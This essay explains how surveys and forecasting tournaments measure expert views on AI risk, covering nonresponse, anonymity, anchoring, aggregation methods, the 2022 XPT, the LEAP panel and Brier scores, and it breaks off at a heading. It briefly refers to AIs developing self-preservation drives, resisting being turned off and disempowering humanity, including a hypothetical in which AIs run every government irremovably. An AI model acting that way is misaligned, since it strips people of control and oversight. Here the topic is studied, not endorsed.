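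Grace suggests offering some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. That would be a good test, because a large payment might persuade busy or mildly sceptical people to respond. It probably wouldn't persuade Dietterich, who thinks researchers should do careful risk analysis instead of guessing.

### Asking what worries people most

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. The team concluded that extinction was not the main worry for most of them.

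That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily write "misinformation", which is already happening. The open question lets people raise any concern, which addresses Dietterich's complaint that the organizers had decided what to worry about. But it doesn't measure how probable people think extinction is. Only 4% of those asked responded, according to AI Impacts, so nonresponse could bias the results at least as much as in the AI Impacts survey.

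In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy preference can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might want to slow down because even that is far too high, while someone who puts it at 20% might think a slowdown would only help the least careful countries.

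### Two surveys of safety researchers in 2021

Bensinger ran a much smaller survey two years before he published the Snapshot. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), he published his methods about a week before the results so that readers could forecast what the respondents would say. One reader predicted a median of 10% for the first question, and the actual median was 20%.

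*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports answers to two questions about how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

Around the same time, three other researchers surveyed 75 people who work on AI safety and governance. The respondents' median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. These estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's result, because the researchers' definition also included deliberate misuse of AI. One of the researchers explained in a reply to *Is one question combining the risk of “too much” AI use* that the definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity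 could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

The choice of organizations explains some of the difference. Of the 27 people in Bensinger's survey who named their employer, five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Bensinger did. Their mean answer to the second question was 80%, while the mean among people from OpenAI was about 21%. Without those five, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. In the other survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. So MIRI staff account for about 5 of the 17 points between 40% and 23%, or somewhat more if some people who didn't name an employer also worked there.

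The other organizers also gave people a list of probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this would make low answers seem more normal. At Harvard, five of the seven options were above 20%. Swapping the two lists would probably have brought the results closer together.

The three researchers behind the 75-person survey later wrote down what they had learned. Before sending it out, they had watched about ten people fill it in while thinking aloud. These testers were good at finding faults but bad at fixing them, and one would sometimes ask for a change that the next wanted to reverse. The best testers came from the survey's target group, so testing used up part of an already small pool of respondents.

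The team had still relied too much on precise questions about vague ideas. Two people could understand a scenario differently and both give a number without anyone noticing the difference. The team would now add more open questions or consider interviews, where an organizer can ask what a respondent means. An experienced survey researcher replied that open questions take much more effort and can cause people to give up. Those who give up are the most easily bored or annoyed, so the remaining respondents are no longer a fair sample.

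### Whether people say what they think

The team of three also learned lessons about confidentiality. They took a while to agree with all the participants on exactly what would become public. They had also promised that nobody else would see the raw answers, and regretted this when they wanted help with the analysis.

Participants can feel pressure to shade their answers. A commenter under Bensinger's results recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in an earlier survey of safety researchers, in August 2020. The commenter was at 65% on things to which they expected many respected colleagues to give only 10%, and worried about making themselves or the community look weird. They gave their true numbers anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. But after two conversations with people they expected to dislike high probabilities of powerful AI arriving soon, they noticed that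 they had given numbers that were unusually low for them.

Bensinger suspected this was common. Someone who says a risk is unlikely but still deserves attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who says it is likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists may also fear causing a panic, or being accused of it, and may not want to spend time defending an unusual view. Optimists have fewer of these worries, so the published estimates could be too low on average.

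The evidence for this theory is mixed. One reader had collected about 15 earlier estimates, mostly public ones from named individuals, and Bensinger's anonymous respondents gave higher estimates than all but about three of them, which fits the theory. But the earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower averages than Bensinger's, which the theory doesn't explain. The reader concluded that something about Bensinger's survey had probably attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers.

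By September 2026 some researchers were willing to give very high numbers under their own names. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neither seems likely to have shaded his answer down much. But these researchers chose to speak, and colleagues who feared the reaction may have said nothing.

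Some employees of AI companies still prefer not to be identified. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies were signing a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. In a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatures (24%) were anonymous. The list doesn't give their reasons, and signing a statement is different from giving a probability, but a form that required real names might well have lost many of these people.

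Pressure can also push estimates up. At a meeting of safety researchers where most people say 25% or more, an answer of 0.1% might look naive or disloyal. Someone who works at an AI company could feel pressure in either direction, depending on whether they are talking to their manager or their friends in AI safety.

Anonymity removes much of this pressure but makes it impossible to ask people about their answers. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners and published only combined results and a few unattributed quotes. That was probably necessary for people in such jobs. But the conversation about Audrey Tang's Snapshot was possible only because a reader knew whose sheet it was.

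An experiment could measure how much people change their answers when their names are attached. The organizers would tell a random half of the invitees that their answers will appear with their names, and promise the other half anonymity. They would also have to count refusals in each half, because if pessimists refuse to be named, the named estimates of risk will be lower even if nobody changes their estimate.

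### Seeing someone else's number first

People can also shift their answers without meaning to. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happened even though the wheel's number was irrelevant to the question.

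A published Snapshot could have a stronger effect than the wheel, because the person who filled it in may know a lot about AI. Moving towards an expert's number can be sensible, and someone who does so deliberately can report both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view. But someone who is anchored can't separate the two, because they don't know what they would have answered without seeing the other sheet.

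Bensinger's warning not to open his own Snapshot first was therefore sensible, but it couldn't help with people who already knew his views. He had the same problem with his 2021 survey, which he decided to run after a forum discussion where he had criticized an analysis for giving AI risk a low probability. He later acknowledged that the discussion might have anchored respondents who had followed it, or that they might have wanted to please someone they knew to be pessimistic.

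On social media, people usually see a Snapshot because someone else has just posted theirs, so the first few sheets can influence all the later ones. A web form could hide other people's answers until a person submits their own, and then let them submit a second set. The first set would still reflect everything the person had read before, but the difference between the two would show how much seeing the other answers had changed theirs.

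## Displaying, comparing and combining answers

Some mistakes on a form are visible without looking at anyone else's answers. Suppose Mei fills in the AI Views Snapshot. She gives 90% to STEM+ AI existing by 2100, and 30% to AIs disempowering humanity within ten years if somebody builds it. These two answers limit several of her others:

- Her answer for 2035 can't be above 90%, because anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2100.
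- She has to give at least 30% to AIs being *able* to disempower humanity within ten years, since they can't do it otherwise.
- If only "world-endangering" AI could disempower humanity, she can give at most 73% to researchers solving enough of alignment that nobody ever builds such AI.

The 73% comes from multiplying her two answers:

$$0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.27.$$

Her answers imply a 27% chance that STEM+ AI arrives by 2100 and disempowers humanity within ten years. A web form could show her this number so that she can check whether she believes it. If she has been telling friends that the risk is about 10%, she needs to change either her answers or that figure.

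The multiplication assumes that AI built by 2100 is as dangerous as AI built later, and it can be far off for earlier dates. If Mei gives 40% to STEM+ AI by 2035, multiplying by 30% gives 12%. But she may think that AI built by 2035 has a 50% chance of disempowering humanity, and AI built between then and 2100 only a 14% chance. Those chances still average to 30%, but the risk from AI built by 2035 is 20%.

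Even experienced forecasters make mistakes of this kind. One XPT participant recalled people who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who expected that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future.

### Audrey Tang's two dates

Audrey Tang's answers, yes to STEM+ AI by 2035 and no by 2100, look like the same mistake but are intentional. Tang expects human scientists to overtake the AI by 2100, partly with the help of AI systems that connect people. One reader found this view "extremely wild", because humans would presumably slow the AIs down. It seemed plausible to that reader only if the law banned powerful STEM+ AI but allowed humans to merge with machines.

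Tang's answers are coherent if "will exist by 2100" means that STEM+ AI exists in that year, but not if it means that somebody will have built it at some point before then. The standard also changes over time, since STEM+ AI has to beat the best human scientists of the time. LEAP avoids this problem by comparing AI with professionals by the standards of 2025.

A form should therefore ask respondents about a falling probability before anyone deletes it. Most of the falling answers that the AI Impacts survey removed were surely mistakes, but HLMI is also defined by comparison with human workers, so the survey would have removed falling answers from anyone who shared Tang's view as well.

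### Where two sheets part

Now suppose Mei compares her sheet with Tom's.

| Statement | Mei | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| STEM+ AI will exist by 2100 | 90% | 85% |
| Within 10 years of it, AIs will be able to disempower humanity | 80% | 75% |
| Within 10 years of it, AIs will disempower humanity | 30% | 2% |
| Researchers will solve enough of alignment | 60% | 90% |

Mei and Tom nearly agree on the first two rows but not on the third. Dividing the third row by the second gives the chance each assigns to AIs taking over if they become able to, which is about 38% for Mei and about 3% for Tom. Arguing about the pace of AI progress would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

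A program that looks for the biggest disagreement shouldn't just subtract the percentages. Mei and Tom are 28 points apart on disempowerment, as are two people who answer 50% and 78%. But Mei's odds are 21 times Tom's, while the odds at 78% are only 3.5 times those at 50%.

Once they have found the row, they still need to know what kind of disagreement it is. One way to find out is to describe a particular future and ask them both about it. For example, suppose that ten years after the first STEM+ AI, AIs run every government and large company. People are healthy and rich, and most are content, but nobody could remove the AIs.

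If Mei calls this future disempowerment and Tom doesn't, they disagree about a definition. If Tom gives this future a 25% chance, for example, his answer under Mei's definition would be about 27%, and they would nearly agree. If they both call it disempowerment but Mei thinks it is much more likely, they disagree about facts and can exchange evidence. If they agree on the label and the probability but Tom would be happy to live in that future, they have different values, and forecasts can't resolve that difference.

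### Polls of researchers and forum readers

Disputes over definitions came up repeatedly in two rounds of polls in 2026, described in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026). Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward ran the polls because the people they talked to had very different impressions of where opinion stood. They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings.

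For the second round, CaML polled a panel of researchers privately, then opened the polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* lists 14 panelists (15 in one version of the announcement) and reports 1,444 votes from readers on 15 statements. People answered on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

The groups differed most on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2. But Howie Lempel, a reader, pointed out that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more focused on suffering. If those seven averaged +3, the other seven would have averaged −0.6, on the same side as the readers. CaML accepted the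 criticism and offered to mention the panel's focus at the top of the post.

Readers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 3.1. That figure alone doesn't show whether readers split into two camps or spread across the scale, because two equal camps at −3 and +3 would have a standard deviation of 3, and answers spread evenly over all 11 points would have one of about 3.2. CaML's published chart of the votes shows two camps.

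The camps may not disagree about any fact, because their views are compatible. According to CaML, people who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention relative to how much suffering is at stake, while people who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention in AI safety than most of the public would give it.

Another statement was that if animals still exist after AGI, "animal suffering will not persist". Several readers objected that some suffering is part of life, and one worried that the statement implied wiping out all animals. CaML replied that it had meant an overwhelming reduction, just as hunger in France can be called "solved" compared with 200 years ago. One reader said their answers to the polls could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions, and wanted questions precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus.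 An organizer agreed that precision mattered but thought more of it could make the polls less accessible.

The polls also didn't separate people who were torn from people who had no idea, so a 0 is as ambiguous as an answer of 50%.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind different estimates of AI risk. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. The survey defined AGI as the Snapshot defines STEM+ AI. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them.

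| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

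The groups hardly differ on whether AIs will want to preserve themselves, but they are far apart on whether people could turn them off. So a safety researcher who wants to persuade an engineer should probably spend less time on what AIs will want and more on why an off switch might fail. (Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.)

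Field describes two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool without goals, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that humans may be unable to control. The clusters are loose, so many people must hold beliefs from both. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

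Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Their answers are probably consistent, since a person can think that the risk is 2%, that newspapers make it sound like 50%, and that 2% is enough to worry about.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who thinks the risks are overstated has little reason to read about them. (Field's abstract says that only 21%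 had *heard* of the term. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

Field also had people read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. However, the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Newcomers' opinions did change noticeably after an hour at the Harvard talk.

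### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 21.2% and the median is 5%. A less familiar way to combine the answers is the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of people's odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

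| Probability | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −1.28 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.60 |

The logarithms average −1.255. Turning this back into odds and then into a probability gives

$$10^{-1.255} \approx 0.0556, \qquad \frac{0.0556}{1 + 0.0556} \approx 5.3\%.$$

The mean makes sense for a decision maker who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. The 80% answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the right number, which contributes 16 of the 21.2 points. The mean also preserves totals. Murphy and colleagues used it for LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios because each person's answers had to add up to 100%. If three people give the scenarios 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to only 70%.

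The median describes a typical respondent's view well, and it's hard to manipulate. If the most worried person exaggerates by writing 99% instead of 80%, the mean rises to 25% but the median stays at 5%. However, the median would also stay at 5% if that person had an excellent reason for the change.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether you apply new evidence before or after combining the answers. Suppose two people at 1% and 50% both learn something that multiplies the odds by ten. They should move to about 9% and 91%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 9% before the news and 50% afterwards, and updating the combined 9% also gives 50%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 25.5% before the news. Updating that figure gives 77%, but averaging the two new answers gives 50%.

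All three averaging methods can be wrong when people know different things. If two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%, their combined evidence justifies 94%, but all three methods would give 80%.

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, however many other people answer. If the lowest of the five answers were 0% instead of 0.1%, the mean and median would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 5.3% to zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny number requires a guess about what the person meant. With 1 in a million, the result is 1.4%, and with 1 in a quadrillion it is 0.02%. Leaving the person out gives 13%, more than twice the original 5.3%, because it removes the most sceptical opinion.

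### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran into all of these problems. It took place from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions over four stages, in which they worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could revise their forecasts. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

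Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups were proportionally closer on catastrophe caused by AI, where the experts' median was about four times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Everyone answered in percentages, and members of the public give far higher estimates in percentages than in odds.

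The superforecasters and experts seem to disagree mostly about what happens after AGI, and less about whether or when it will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' median. The starting figures are for the people who answered this survey. The conditional question also wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI, which may account for part of the rise.

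### Four months of argument

The organizers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if people had been methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, with no risk that they would soon be proved wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

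Participants had more mundane explanations. One said their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people meant to do the persuading had left.

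Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the tournament's discussion was too thin because it covered so many questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says his main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this person began to think the problem might be solvable. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people are more likely to persuade each other once they have found the particular belief on which they differ. The tournament's results don't show how often that would work, because most of the discussion wasn't organized that way.

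### From one in 100 billion to 92%

The group medians hide very large differences between participants. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted each participant's forecast for 2100 into a constant yearly risk. For extinction caused by AI, the lowest answer above zero corresponds to a total risk of about 1 in 100 billion, and the highest to about 92%. With the top and bottom 5% excluded, the highest remaining yearly risk was still 489,000 times the lowest.

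Seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Grilo considers a zero unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive. He assumes that these people meant "astronomically low". The table excludes the zeros. Its last column gives the total risk if the yearly risk stays the same until 2100.

| Method | Yearly risk | Total by 2100 |
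|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

All three results come from the same answers, but the highest is 22 times the lowest. Removing the zeros also affects the geometric mean. If each of the seven people who answered zero had instead written 1 in a quadrillion per year, the geometric mean would fall to about a third of the figure in the table, while the mean would hardly change.

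The 1.0% also depends partly on who was recruited. It lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and would have been higher with fewer superforecasters. Selection also affected the groups themselves, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Organizers can try to avoid this by giving more weight to people with better judgment, but they need some way to identify those people. One possible sign is how well someone predicts other participants' answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best had a median of about 0.09% for extinction through AI, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. However, superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, which makes it easier for them to guess each other's answers.

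Combining forecasts can still improve accuracy. On questions that have already been resolved, the XPT's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those questions were about the near future, and it's unclear whether the same holds for forecasts of extinction.

Scott Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the results. He couldn't find a good excuse for dismissing them, but he was unimpressed by the sceptical arguments McCluskey had encountered, and he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He joked that he was following the example of the experts and superforecasters by refusing to move further.

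### Uncertainty and disagreement

The ranges that LEAP's experts give make it possible to calculate how much of the overall spread comes from their own uncertainty and how much from disagreement. The calculation uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within people} + \text{variance between people}.$$

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each expert's estimate is 10² = 100. The two estimates are each 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total of 200. If both experts expected 20% with standard deviations of 14 points, the total would be almost the same, at 196, but none of it would come from disagreement.

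Across all of LEAP's questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Even if the experts came to agree completely, about half of the spread would remain until more evidence arrived.

A chart should show each expert's central estimate as a dot and that expert's range as a bar. A single line for the median would hide disagreement between experts. On one question, for example, a quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. For probabilities of extinction, the axis should be logarithmic, with a separate column for people who answered zero.

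The Snapshot doesn't collect enough information for LEAP's calculation. A form could collect the years by which a person thinks STEM+ AI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to arrive.

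## Repeating the questions and checking the forecasts

When the average answer in a yearly survey goes up, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. Suppose 100 researchers give their probability of an AI catastrophe, half of them at 5% and half at 25%, so that the mean is 15%. A year later, 30 of the people at 5% have lost interest and don't reply. The mean is now

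$$\frac{20 \times 5\% + 50 \times 25\%}{70} \approx 19\%.$$

A newspaper could report that concern about AI had risen by more than a quarter, even though nobody had changed their estimate. The same dropouts could also hide a real change. If all the worried people had lowered their estimates from 25% to 19%, the mean would still be 15%.

The remedy is to question the same people again and compare only those who answered both times.

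### LEAP's panel, nine months apart

LEAP's organizers recruited a standing panel for this reason. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Roughly once a month, panelists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and all participants can win prizes for accurate forecasts.

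Some experts drop out even though they are paid. Murphy and colleagues report that the number who finished a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% before the third. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The organizers give less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can only correct for things the organizers know about people, and they can't know who left because they thought the questions were silly.

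In the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They answered again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. The table gives the mean expected level.

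| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes can't come from people joining or leaving the panel. They also combine movement in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. A reader who saw only the averages would probably think the whole panel had moved up slightly.

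The question names a year, which makes answers from different rounds easier to compare. A question about "the next ten years" would have covered a different period each time, so people might have had to change their answers even if they hadn't changed their minds. The comparison leaves out everyone who quit, and people who keep answering surveys about AI for nine months may react to the news differently from people who don't.

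Repeating a survey can also show whether forecasters update too slowly, which a single survey can't. Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimates will move, so someone who expects to be at 30% next year should say 30% now. One rise after a surprising year is fine, but if the panel's estimates go up in wave after wave, the panelists are reacting too slowly to what they see.

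### Thirteen years earlier within one year

The best-known shift in expert opinion comes from the AI Impacts survey, but it isn't a matched comparison. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, and then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

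The last two surveys used the same questions, and ChatGPT came out between them, so many researchers had probably changed their minds. But the organizers invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, so some of the 13-year difference between the forecasts may come from adding authors from the new venues.

A later survey suggests that such dates can vary by several years. In 2023, the combined forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, or about 2050. The organizers surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median for such a problem was then about 2054. AI had become much better at mathematics that year, so researchers probably hadn't become more pessimistic. Different respondents, or a different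 way of summarizing their answers, could easily explain the four-year difference.

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, revises its views by checking its forecasts against events. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario gives many figures for particular dates, so anyone can compare them with what happens. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable items was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

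At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Applying 75% to the same calendar gives roughly August 2027 to November 2028, so five months of new data moved the end of the scenario about half a year earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which would make the dates later again. The averaging method matters about as much as the new data did, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

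### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether any of these people are good at forecasting requires a score, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

In the XPT of 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 two did. The superforecasters' score on this question is

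$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95,$$

which is almost the worst possible. The experts had given 8.6% and score 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, so both would have looked excellent.

The square makes it pay to be honest. Suppose you think an event is 60% likely. If you answer 60%, you expect to score

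$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

If you exaggerate and answer 90%, you'll do better when the event happens but much worse when it doesn't, and your expected score is 0.33.

### What the tournament's forecasters missed

The Olympiad question was one of four about AI progress that the Forecasting Research Institute checked in its September 2025 report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The other three were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

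| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1-in-30,000 chance of all four happening. But the misses are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, because language models improved at everything at once, and anyone who underestimated them in general would have missed all four.

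The experts' advantage didn't extend to the whole tournament. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had an answer by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

One group forecast benchmark results far more accurately. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X predicted how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most had only a few years' experience in AI, and half thought HLMI would exist by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

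| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
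| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median happened to fall in between.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects on the world. They expected revenue to grow a little more than threefold, and their forecast was too low by nearly half. Some of the error came from the survey's starting value, which was several months out of date. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

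They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI deleted the category. Anyone writing a list meant to last for years should expect some measures to disappear, and should say in advance who will decide the outcome if one does.

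About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Over the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges contained the answer. That is very good, though the share varied from 87% for software repairs to 58% for revenue. People who fill in an optional box may also be more careful than the rest.

A reader can sometimes detect overconfidence before the result is known. In *forecasting ai 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people to predict how well AI would do in a programming contest by 2027 by giving ranges they were 90% sure of. They could answer "0 to 100", which was certain to contain the result. But the ranges they gave were so narrow and so spread out that no possible result can fall inside more than half of them. If these people were well calibrated, nine out of ten ranges would contain the result.

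### A forecast for December, nearly met in May

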